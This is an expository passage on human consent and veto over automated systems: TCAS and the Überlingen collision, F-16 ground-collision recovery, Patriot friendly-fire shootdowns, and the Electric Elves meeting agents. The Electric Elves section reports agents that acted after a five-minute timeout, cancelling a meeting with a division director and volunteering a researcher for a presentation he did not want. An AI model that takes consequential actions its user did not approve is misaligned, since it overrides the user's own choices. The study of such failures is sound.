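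Longer thresholds would give pilots more time but also cause more needless alerts. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, several manufacturers built collision avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters. The FAA and the airlines concluded that these systems would raise so many needless alarms around busy airports that crews would stop believing them.

The computer chooses an order by projecting both a climb and a descent and comparing the vertical separation each would produce. It avoids making the aircraft cross each other's altitude if it can, and picks the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough separation. For most cruising altitudes, the required separation is 600 feet. If both aircraft have TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link. The one that chooses first restricts the other to the opposite direction, so if one pilot hears "Climb, climb", the other hears "Descend, descend".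 If both computers choose the same direction at the same moment, the one on the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The design assumes that the pilot starts the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, accelerates at a quarter of g and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the computer later strengthens the order, the design assumes that the pilot responds within 2.5 seconds and reaches 2,500 feet per minute.

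Suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude, 35 seconds from meeting, and only one responds. By these figures, its pilot has a little over four seconds beyond the assumed response time of 5 seconds to question the order. If the pilot starts after 5 seconds, the aircraft moves about 710 feet up or down by the closest approach. Each further second of delay reduces that distance by 25 feet, so a pilot who starts after 10 seconds misses the 600-foot target.

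### The Überlingen collision

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft was flying north from Bergamo to Brussels, and a Tupolev 154 was flying west from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers. They collided near Überlingen, on Lake Constance, killing all 71 people on board. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's federal air accident bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the memory of the Tupolev's TCAS computer. Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet, and one air traffic controller in Zurich was handling both.

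| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev | Air traffic controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic, traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Descend, descend"; the pilot complies | TCAS: "Climb, climb"; the crew has begun to descend | |
| 21:35:03 | | Acknowledges and keeps descending | Repeats the instruction |
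| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "Increase descent" | | |
| 21:35:19 | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | | Does not hear the report |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS: "Increase climb" | Radar first clearly shows the Boeing descending |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev's copilot, who was sitting behind the other pilots with no assigned duties, pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down," meaning the air traffic controller. The copilot asked, "Descend?", but the controller repeated his instruction, which cut the discussion short. The BFU assumes that the crew would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. The controller began his instruction only seven seconds before TCAS ordered the climb, but in that time the pilot in command had already made a decision.

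The TCAS orders would have prevented the collision if both crews had followed them. The air traffic controller's instruction would also have prevented it if TCAS had not told the Boeing to descend too. But one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. A pilot who rejects a bad route around a storm affects only one flight, but one who descends against a TCAS order to climb is likely to be flying towards an aircraft whose crew has just been told to descend.

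The pilots' rules did not settle whether a TCAS advisory or an air traffic control instruction had priority. ICAO's procedures for pilots described TCAS as an aid and left them full authority to choose how to resolve a conflict. ICAO's warning against manoeuvring opposite to an advisory was in an annex made up mainly of technical specifications. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a backup to air traffic control, which could mean that air traffic control came first, but it also said pilots must follow an advisory that conflicted with a clearance. The Tupolev's manual named air traffic control instructions and looking out of the window as the most important ways to avoid a collision. It listed the response to "Climb, climb" as a recommendation, but on another page it prohibited any manoeuvre against an advisory. A European leaflet told pilots to follow the advisory if it conflicted with an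 air traffic control instruction, but the leaflet had no legal force for these two operators.

Neither crew had practised in a simulator for a TCAS advisory that contradicted the air traffic controller. The Tupolev's pilots had learned about TCAS only in a classroom and aboard an aircraft on the ground. The Boeing's pilots had used a simulator, but their exercises did not include such a conflict.

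### What the air traffic controller could not see

The air traffic controller was working alone at two workstations, on two radio frequencies, while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision, and he did not know it was off. The maintenance work had also cut the direct telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own equipment and tried eleven times to phone him, but could not get through. Meanwhile, he was trying to arrange the landing of a delayed Airbus at Friedrichshafen.

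When the controller noticed the danger, his screen did not show that TCAS had issued orders. The aircraft's equipment could send this information to the ground, but nobody had activated the link. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds. At 21:35:12 the Boeing's displayed altitude had changed by only 100 feet, within the normal tolerance. The next update came eight seconds before the collision. He had seen the Tupolev start down, considered the problem solved, and moved to the other workstation to answer the Airbus. The Boeing's report arrived during the Airbus's call.

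ICAO already told air traffic controllers not to redirect an aircraft once its pilot had reported an advisory. Here the report came 23 seconds after the advisory, because the Boeing's pilot in command was flying alone while the copilot returned from the lavatory and the frequency was busy. The emergency lasted 36 seconds, and a rule that depends on a spoken report offers little protection in so short a time.

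### Whom pilots must obey now

In October 2002 the BFU recommended that ICAO require pilots to follow resolution advisories even when air traffic control says otherwise. ICAO's procedures now require pilots to follow an advisory at once unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Under US guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation". Air traffic controllers must not contradict an advisory that a crew has reported, and are not responsible for keeping that aircraft apart from others until the manoeuvre is over.

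TCAS can give a bad order, because it relies on the altitude that the other aircraft reports and because that aircraft may manoeuvre in a way that defeats the order. The FAA's safety study found that TCAS would cause some critical near-collisions but would cut the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without the system. Always obeying is therefore safer on average, even though a pilot will occasionally obey a bad order.

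A pilot with discretion would need some way to recognise bad orders, and at night he has very little evidence to judge them by. The Tupolev's commander apparently saw the Boeing almost a minute before the collision, but the BFU found that neither crew could have judged the other aircraft's height or path by eye until the last few seconds. The chance of correcting a wrong order, q in the rule for asking, was therefore close to zero. The Tupolev's crew showed that the chance of spoiling a right order, r, was not negligible.

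TCAS also failed to adapt when a crew disobeyed it. It could already reverse its orders if a crew flew the wrong way, but only after the aircraft had crossed in altitude and were then more than 100 feet apart vertically. The designers had set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made crews trust the system less. The Boeing and the Tupolev descended almost together, so they never met the conditions. Überlingen and a 2001 near-collision in Japan, in which a pilot had also manoeuvred against an advisory, prompted new logic in version 7.1 for aircraft that climb or descend together. *TCAS II version 7.1* notes that crews do not see the change. They must still follow the latest order.

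### From "Adjust vertical speed" to "Level off"

Version 7.1 also corrected an order that pilots sometimes misunderstood. An aircraft climbing towards another may only need to climb more slowly, for example at no more than 1,000 feet per minute. In version 7.0 the voice announced this as "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It used the same words for an aircraft descending too fast, so the pilot had to read the required rate from coloured markings on an instrument.

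The correct response was always to reduce the vertical speed. Reviews of flights after version 7.0 entered service found several encounters in which pilots increased it instead, which brought the aircraft closer together. The older version 6.04a had used clearer wording, "Reduce climb, reduce climb" or "Reduce descent, reduce descent", but the new message didn't specify whether to increase or reduce the speed.

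Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off" and changed the manoeuvre. A pilot who would previously have had to slow the climb or descent to 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet per minute must now stop it altogether. The FAA acknowledges that this is stronger than necessary. Levelling off disturbs the flight more than correctly following the old order would have, but the pilot no longer has to work out which way to go, as the old phrase required even though it was also a command, like those in the icing experiment.

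Designers had already changed orders because of how pilots behaved. Before version 7.0, TCAS sometimes ordered a descending aircraft to climb, or a climbing one to descend, when the crew probably intended to level off at a safe altitude. Pilots did not follow most of these orders. In such encounters, version 7.0 therefore first orders a limit on vertical speed and strengthens the order only if the aircraft does not respond.

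### Autopilots and ACAS X

Under the procedures in force in 2002, the pilot had to switch off the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. The Boeing's pilot did this about two seconds after the advisory, and the BFU judged the response correct. Even so, the aircraft took about 14 seconds from the advisory to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. A pilot who took the full 5 seconds the design allows for a response, and then accelerated as it assumes, would have reached that speed in about 8 seconds.

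On some newer aircraft, the autopilot can fly the TCAS advisory itself. Airbus first certified this function on the A380 in 2009. The automation then acts instead of advising, while the pilots monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot. This answers Bainbridge's objection to using a person merely to pass on a computer's instruction. It also removes the delay in the pilots' response and the risk of manoeuvring the wrong way by mistake. However, a crew that trusts the air traffic controller more than TCAS can still take over and follow the controller's instruction to descend.

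ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, chooses its orders differently. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote and repeatedly amended. For ACAS X, engineers built a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and how pilots respond, and assigned penalties to near-collisions, unnecessary alerts and reversals. A computer then calculated the order with the lowest expected penalty for each situation and stored the results in tables. LookOut used the same kind of calculation to decide whether to offer help with a calendar, but the stakes are much higher for ACAS X, and its calculation treats the response to an order as uncertain.

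The airliner version still orders pilots to climb or descend, while a version for uncrewed aircraft can also order turns and have the aircraft carry them out automatically. Standards bodies published the airliner standard in 2018. A draft FAA circular covers several variants of ACAS II, the international category that includes TCAS II. Most airliners still carry TCAS II.

### Taking over without asking

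Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have lost their bearings, are concentrating on a target, or have fainted during a hard turn. Because an unconscious pilot can't follow a spoken order, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force introduced on the F-16 in 2014, flies the recovery itself.

The computer continuously calculates the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. When the path reaches a safety margin above the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then returns control to the pilot. Markers on the pilot's display move together as the recovery approaches, but the system starts it without requiring the pilot's approval.

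The designers gave the system three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. The second is hard to meet because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. A system that pulled up during normal low flying would spoil attacks, and pilots would switch it off. The system therefore waits until about a second and a half before it would be too late to recover. A pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have pulled up by then. The pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

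In 2016 a student pilot fainted during a hard turn over Arizona, and the F-16 went into a dive. The system recovered the aircraft while an instructor in another plane was shouting at the student to pull up. By the early 2020s, the Air Force and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had credited the system with saving at least ten F-16s.

### When asking cannot help

Both systems deal with emergencies in which asking would take too long. Let T be the time left when the trigger fires, m the time the manoeuvre needs, and h the time a person needs to notice a question, decide and answer. A question can help only if

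T > h + m.

If T is shorter than this, the operator cannot answer in time, so q is zero. The condition for asking, (1 − p)qL > c + prL, then becomes 0 > c + prL, which can never be true because neither c (the harm done by an interruption) nor r (the share of right actions the operator spoils) can be negative. Better operator training makes no difference unless it shortens h.

For TCAS at cruising altitude, T is 35 seconds, and one aircraft takes about 26 seconds to gain 600 feet, leaving roughly 9 seconds for everything the pilot does before the manoeuvre begins. The Zurich air traffic controller's first instruction took almost eight seconds to transmit, so a pilot who radioed the ground for advice would use up nearly all of that time before hearing a reply. The pilot has time to carry out an order but not to discuss it. The F-16 pilot has about a second and a half, which is often too little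 even to carry out an order.

The shortage of time is partly a design choice, because the designer decides when the system triggers. At Überlingen, the missing visual alert would have given the air traffic controller about two more minutes to consult the crews and separate the aircraft. An earlier trigger leaves time to consult people but produces more false alarms, since most aircraft that are two minutes from a possible collision will miss each other anyway. A later intervention is more likely to be right, but people are less likely to be able to stop it if it is wrong. A system can combine the two by warning people early enough to act and intervening late if they do not.

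The inequality also shows only that a question would be useless, not that the machine should act alone. That depends on the harm the machine does when it is wrong. An unnecessary pull-up usually wastes a few seconds of a fighter pilot's time and spoils a manoeuvre. An air defence crew has similarly little time to veto a launch, but if the battery has mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile, launching without the crew's answer can kill the people on board.

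## Patriot missile batteries: consent, veto and the time to decide

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles. Its crews can run it under consent, so that it launches only with their approval, or under veto, so that it launches unless they stop it. The crews in the two shootdowns were probably working under different protocols, and neither loss was simply a failure to veto a launch in time.

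### What the crew sees and does

The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) describes the basic unit, the firing battery, as a radar, up to eight launchers with four missiles each, and a control station in a truck-mounted shelter. Only the control station is staffed during a battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications. The computer tracks what the radar detects, labels each object as hostile, unknown or one of several grades of friend, and ranks targets by priority.

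The label depends partly on how the object moves and partly on a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a radio query, and equipment on a friendly aircraft answers with a code. If that equipment fails, the computer has to classify the aircraft by its flight path and the lack of a reply.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only when the crew choose a target that the computer has processed and order the launch. In automatic mode, the computer chooses targets and fires, while the crew watch and can override it. They can also abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes automatic mode as nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which the crew can influence the computer's decisions.

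The logic of automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode. Crews still switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War, because a ballistic missile arrives too fast for people to work through every step of an engagement. Hawley thinks the Army came out of the war with too much confidence in automatic mode.

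Iraq's Al Samoud missile took three to four minutes to reach its target, and its Al Hussein took six to seven, according to class slides published by MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). A crew has only the time left after the radar finds the missile.

### The Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. Two Tornados were returning from Iraq on the night of 22 March. As the second began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, apparently coming straight at them. The battery sent an IFF query and got no answer. The crew fired in self-defence, and their missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

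According to Scharre's *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode, which required human approval for each engagement, and the operator accepted the computer's wrong identification. The British summary does not name the mode, but it says that the crew launched the missile and had about a minute to decide whether to engage, which also fits a consent requirement.

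Some evidence suggests instead that Patriot fired automatically. The MIT slides list both shoot-downs as "believed" to have happened in automatic mode. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's operating protocol in the war "largely automatic", but it was describing the whole deployment. Scharre's account is more specific to this battery, so the Tornado shoot-down was most likely a failure of consent. The British inquiry also blamed "autonomous" operation, but it meant that the battery had no direct link to its battalion headquarters, not that it fired by itself.

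The crew had little basis for refusing. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world, and the inquiry thought they should have been limited to the known threat from Iraq. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of the airspace. The missing IFF reply seemed to confirm the threat, but it added no new evidence because the computer had already used it as one of the criteria for classifying the aircraft.

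The Patriot operators had also learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command found that they had followed the rules of engagement and fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The British figure is about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew could perhaps have waited if they had a minute, but not if they had less than ten seconds.

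Consent gave the Tornado no protection because the crew answered, and their answer was yes. Suppose that, when a launch would be wrong, a crew stops it with probability q, approves it with probability a, and fails to decide in time with probability s, so that the three add up to 1. If the crew judge equally well under both styles, the chance that the wrong launch goes ahead is

a under consent, and a + s under veto.

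The choice between consent and veto therefore matters only when the crew do not decide. If q is 0.1, a is 0.8 and s is 0.1, consent lets through 80 per cent of wrong launches and veto lets through 90 per cent. Training a crew to answer fast reduces s, which narrows the difference further. Consent also blocks a share s of needed launches, which can have very serious consequences in missile defence.

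### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they had the batteries put their launchers on standby while the computers stayed in automatic mode. A battery could then track a target and decide to engage it, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. In effect, commanders had added a consent step to a veto system, because a battery would no longer fire if nobody acted.

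In early April, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the error to radars working close together. When they follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce a false missile track, or "ghost track". The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant for the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

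The interceptor was a PAC-3, which switches on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by hitting it. The seeker searched for the ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The accident began when someone who did not know that the battery was in automatic mode, or had forgotten it under pressure, gave an order that removed the only barrier to a launch. The same order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. If firing had required a separate approval, an order to prepare for a launch would not also have been consent to fire.

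Once the missile was in the air, the remaining safeguard was a veto, the power to abort it. An Army board of inquiry thought there had been enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed the board's confidence to hindsight.

### How far to trust an alarm

US Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. With so few cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 52 per cent. The other nine engagements were against real ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of these successful and the ninth probably successful. It called the missile defence a substantial success.

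Friendly aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the coalition had about 60 Patriot batteries. If every battery had observed every sortie once, the batteries would have had about 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy. An error rate of one in a million would then have produced two or three false alarms. With nine real missiles, roughly one alarm in five would have been false, even though the computer would almost never have been wrong about any single aircraft.

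Whether to ask a person also depends on the cost of missing a real attack. Let W be the loss from a wrong launch and M the loss from failing to fire at a real missile. If p is the chance that the alarm is right and r the chance that the operator blocks a launch that is needed, the earlier rule for asking becomes

(1 − p)qW > c + prM.

If p is 9/11 and a missed missile is as bad as a wrong launch, then ignoring the loss from interruption, c, asking is worthwhile only if q is more than 4.5 times r. If a missed missile is ten times as bad, q has to be more than 45 times r, so an operator who stops half the wrong launches must block fewer than about one in 90 of the right ones. The MIT slides suggest an even greater imbalance, with possibly thousands of deaths from a missed missile and fewer than ten from hitting a friendly aircraft.

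But using one value of p for all alarms is misleading. Nine of the ten engagements against supposed ballistic missiles were right. The Tornado was the only supposed anti-radiation missile that a US battery engaged, and that alarm was false. One case cannot establish a rate, but it is a reason to set a different protocol for each type of alarm. Crews could let the computer act quickly against ballistic missiles but require a check from another source before firing at an anti-radiation missile.

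After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, chose a much stricter form of consent. It barred the batteries from firing without its authorisation, even in self-defence. Hawley thought that authorisation would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile, but no more arrived during the campaign, so his prediction was not tested. Similar restrictions still applied when he wrote in 2017.

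Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports an Army briefing that recommended running the Patriot system manually. The Defense Science Board asked for more operator involvement, and for changes to software, displays and training to support it.

*Machine Failing* argues that even an experienced crew would have had very little time or information to override the computer's identification. It places more of the blame on how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They left most testing with users until the design was nearly complete, when a basic fault was hard to correct. Hawley makes the same criticism of the development process but also gives weight to training. After 1991, the Army had reduced its crews' training and experience.

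A later test of new Patriot software gives some support to both views. The Army had expanded the battalion command post to give its staff a fuller picture before they fired, but Hawley judged that attacks on friendly aircraft, and conditions that could lead to them, still occurred far too often in the test. Training for the test had also gone badly, so the result cannot separate the effect of the new command post from that of poor preparation.

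### Does more automation make failures worse?

Patriot's record is too small to show how a crew's performance changes as automation increases. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) pooled 18 experiments to look for a general pattern and concluded that more automation improves performance in routine work but harms it when the automation fails. If that holds for missile defence, automatic mode would help most in an ordinary attack and do the most harm when the computer misclassifies a friendly aircraft as a missile.

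Laboratory experimenters often study failure by making people take over a task without warning. Kaber and Endsley, for example, returned their students to manual control for one minute at three random points in a ten-minute trial.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results apply to complex work. Only four of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used people other than students, and one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the four separately, using the same measure as the meta-analysis, Kendall's tau. This rank correlation is 1 if performance improves at every step up in automation, −1 if it falls at every step, and 0 if it has no consistent direction.

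For routine performance, tau was −0.82 in a study of drone routing, 0 in two other studies, and 1 in Sarter and Schroeder's experiment on pilots and icing. Jamieson and Skraaning added early results from their own study of licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control-room simulator, with four levels of automated procedures. More automation made no consistent difference to the operators' performance or workload. It improved their situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening and what would happen next, although the trade-off predicts a decline. The effect was large, with a partial eta-squared of 0.30, which means that the level of automation accounted for 30 per cent of the variation in awareness once the other measured influences were set aside.

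These results are a good reason not to apply the meta-analysis to a control room without further evidence. They are much weaker evidence about what happens when automation fails. Only one of the five studies, with air traffic controllers, had a result for the main task after a return to manual control, and its tau was 0. That is weak evidence of no effect, because the method ranks conditions by whether they differ significantly, so a study too small to detect a real difference would also score 0. Jamieson and Skraaning used this ranking method to make the comparison, but they have doubts about it too.

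Their paper was a reply to David Kaber, who had defended levels of automation as a basis for predicting how people perform. Kaber accepted that individual experiments conflict, but argued that the levels are convenient for designers and that researchers should keep them until they have something better. He wanted more detailed models. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that detailed models need large amounts of data on human performance, which the field has failed to collect in 65 years. They also saw no use in a convenient model that predicts badly, particularly for safety-critical equipment. Several airlines had written rigid levels into their policies and then dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot functions in ways that do not fit a single scale.

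Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the meta-analysis can guide design for simple tasks. Patriot crews run a complex system, and in that respect they are closer to the reactor operators than to the students. But the Army's board of inquiry criticised crew training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and Hawley found inexperienced people in key positions. If expertise is what protects reactor operators from the harm seen in the laboratory, the crews of 2003 had too little of it to count on the same protection.

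### What a veto needs

A veto is useful only if the crew have time to understand the situation before the missile launches. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". A crew who have watched a quiet screen for hours must spend part of that minute working out what is happening. Firing later gives them more time, and it also gives the computer a chance to correct itself, as it probably would have done with the Tornado. If the threat is real, though, the delay uses up time needed to intercept it. The ability to abort a missile in flight extends the veto by a few seconds, but it helps only if someone notices the mistake in that time.

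The crew also need evidence that the computer has not already used. In *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, McCarthy (2013) notes that the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado relied on only the encrypted Mode 4 of IFF for identification. Nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that McCarthy thinks would have served as a double check. Mode 1 might not have helped, because the British inquiry suspected that the power supply in the Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, which could have silenced both modes. Information from headquarters would have been more independent, since other units might have recognised the aircraft by other means. But the battery could reach headquarters only by voice, through a neighbouring battery, and McCarthy judged that too slow for a check during an apparent attack.

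Independent evidence also has to be easy to read. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. *Machine Failing* explains that the display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to calculate it during combat from readings taken at different times. They had about four minutes from when the aircraft appeared on radar to when they decided to fire, far longer than the Patriot crew had.

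Even with time and evidence, a crew will not look for a mistake if they believe the computer does not make them. In Hawley's view, a poorly trained crew leaves an automated system fully automatic in practice, whatever formal authority the crew have. Army tests before the war had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but operator training did not include the problem. The Patriot crew who fired on the Tornado needed to know this, and to know that almost everything in the sky above them was friendly. Crews have since practised cases like those of 2003 and learned how to question the computer's identification.

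## Office assistants that stopped waiting for an answer

The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado answered the computer, so it made no difference what the computer would have done without an answer. Office workers often fail to answer because they are driving, teaching or talking to someone else, so the designers of an office assistant have to decide what it should do when that happens. A research group at the University of Southern California (USC) tried several rules on its own members in 2000.

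The Electric Elves were a team of software agents that handled routine coordination for nine or ten researchers (Chalupsky, Gil and colleagues, *Electric Elves*, 2002). Each researcher had an agent called Friday, which acted as the controller, with the researcher as its operator. Friday tracked the user's location through their calendar, a GPS receiver, infrared signals inside the building and activity on their computer. If the user seemed unlikely to reach a meeting on time, Friday sent a message to their phone or handheld computer asking whether to cancel the meeting, delay it or let the others go ahead. It then passed the answer on to the other participants.

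The user usually knew better than Friday whether they would make the meeting, but could not always reply. USC Viterbi's *The Hardest Working Elves in Cyberspace* (2001) describes a case in which it worked well for the agent to act alone. Milind Tambe, who led the group, was stuck in traffic on a trip to the airport to pick up a visitor. His agent detected from GPS data that he would be late and postponed his meeting.

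### Waiting indefinitely, then acting after five minutes

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published 2002) explains how the early versions of Friday failed. At first, Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, it recorded about a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions by itself in future. A learning program turned the answers into two decision trees, which are branching series of simple tests. One tree chose the action, and the other determined whether Friday should ask first.

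A similar method had worked in an earlier program that advised one person on scheduling, but it had a serious flaw in a team. When the second tree called for a question, Friday waited indefinitely for the answer. Meanwhile, the other participants wasted time in the meeting room because the missing person's agent had told them nothing.

The group then added a time limit. If the user did not answer within five minutes, Friday took the action the first tree recommended. This helped, but once the system was running around the clock, it made some dramatic mistakes. Tambe's agent cancelled a meeting with the division director. The agent of David Pynadath, another member of the group, cancelled the weekly research meeting when the time limit ran out. A third agent postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. Tambe's agent also volunteered him for a presentation he did not want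 to give.

A longer time limit would not have prevented all of these. Scerri and colleagues blame the cancelled meeting with the director on a rule that Friday had over-generalised from its training examples. The agent that kept postponing was applying its rule correctly, but the rule did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. In the other two cases, the time limit forced an agent to make a decision it was not equipped to make. Friday might have learned to handle such cases with far more training data, but one user's meetings could not provide enough.

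It is easier to choose what an assistant should do when the user doesn't answer if doing nothing causes no harm. ServiceNow's *Meeting scheduler AI agent* describes a current product that shows the user a preview of an invitation and creates the event if the user approves. If the user doesn't answer, the calendar stays as it was. By contrast, Friday was often dealing with a meeting that was about to start, and every minute without an answer wasted other people's time.

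### Strategies that plan for silence

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with a transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of steps that each either give someone control of the decision or change the arrangements with the rest of the team. H stands for giving the decision to the human, A for giving it to the agent, and D for a change that allows more time, such as postponing the meeting. The sequence ends when whoever has control makes the decision.

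The five-minute rule, written H(5)A, is to ask the human, wait up to five minutes, and then act. HDHA means ask, delay, ask again, and then act. Horvitz's one-step rule for asking, by contrast, does not cover the case where the user never replies.

The expected utility of a strategy is

EU = ∫ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt,

where the integral runs over all times t from 0 onwards. The terms have the following meanings.

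- P(t) is the response probability, which describes how likely a decision is at each moment. Strictly, it is a probability density, so the area under it up to five minutes gives the chance of an answer within five minutes.
- Q(t) is the decision quality, the average worth of a decision by whoever has control at time t. It takes account of how often they are wrong and how much their mistakes cost.
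- W(t) is the waiting cost, the total harm from leaving the matter undecided until t. It can rise until a deadline, after which further waiting does no more harm.

If the agent asks and then acts after T minutes, the integral splits into two parts:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) [Q(t) − W(t)] dt + u [a − W(T)].

Here u is the chance that the human has not answered by time T, and a is the worth of the agent's own decision.

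A delay has a cost, k, which the team pays at once, and a value, v, which is the amount of time it buys. If the agent postpones the meeting at time d, the combined cost of waiting and delay at a later time t is

k + W(d) + [W(t − v) − W(d − v)].

If Friday postpones a three o'clock meeting by 15 minutes just as it is due to start, waiting another minute for an answer does only as much harm as it would have at 2:45, before anyone was in the meeting room.

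### A worked example

The strategies can be compared using invented figures. The user answers within five minutes with probability 0.7, after two minutes on average, and otherwise never answers that request. An answer is worth 10 points, and each minute of waiting subtracts 0.5. A meeting that nobody ever decides about is worth −20 in total. Friday's own decision is worth −15, because it often cancels or moves the wrong meeting. A delay subtracts 3 and lets Friday ask again, with the same chance of an answer in a second five-minute period.

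| Strategy | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | −15 | −15.00 |
| Ask and wait forever | 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (−20) | 0.30 |
| Ask, then act | 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (−2.5 − 15) | 1.05 |
| Ask, delay, ask again, then act | 0.7 × (10 − 1) + 0.3 × (−2.5 − 3 + 1.05) | 4.97 |

In the last row, 1.05 is the value of starting again with the ask-then-act strategy after the delay.

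The time limit adds less than one point, because Friday's decision is nearly as bad as no decision. The delay adds almost four, because it raises the correction probability, here the chance of an answer before Friday has to decide alone, from 0.7 to 0.91.

A time limit can also make things worse. If Friday's decision is worth −30, as it might be for a meeting with the division director, asking and then acting gives −3.45, which is worse than waiting forever. Adding a delay and a second request raises the value to 3.6.

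The delay can be worthwhile even if the user is less likely to answer the second request than the first. With the original figures, the probability of an answer to the second request must be above about 0.21. If the user has left their phone at home, the probability will be lower than that, and the delay will only annoy their colleagues.

The example also shows how an agent could postpone a meeting 50 times. If every delay carries a penalty of 3, another delay always raises the expected utility. A second delay raises it from 4.97 to 6.14, and later ones add less. In practice, colleagues become more annoyed each time. If the penalty doubles with each delay, Friday should accept penalties of 3, 6 and 12, then act rather than accept 24 for a fourth delay. The deployed system also allowed at most three delays.

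### How long to wait

The five-minute limit was arbitrary, and in some circumstances there should be no limit. Suppose each minute of waiting loses 0.5 and the user is equally likely to answer in any minute, however long they have been silent. If the average reply takes five minutes, the expected loss from further waiting is always 2.5. The user's decision is worth 25 more than Friday's in the example, so if asking was worthwhile at the start, waiting is still worthwhile an hour later. If the average reply takes an hour, the expected loss is 30, which is more than 25, so Friday should act at once without asking.

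An assistant can be justified in taking a decision back from the user if each extra minute of waiting does more harm than the last, as when a room fills with impatient people, or if the user's silence is evidence that no answer is coming. In the worked example, a user who has not answered a request within five minutes never will, so the assistant gains nothing by waiting longer.

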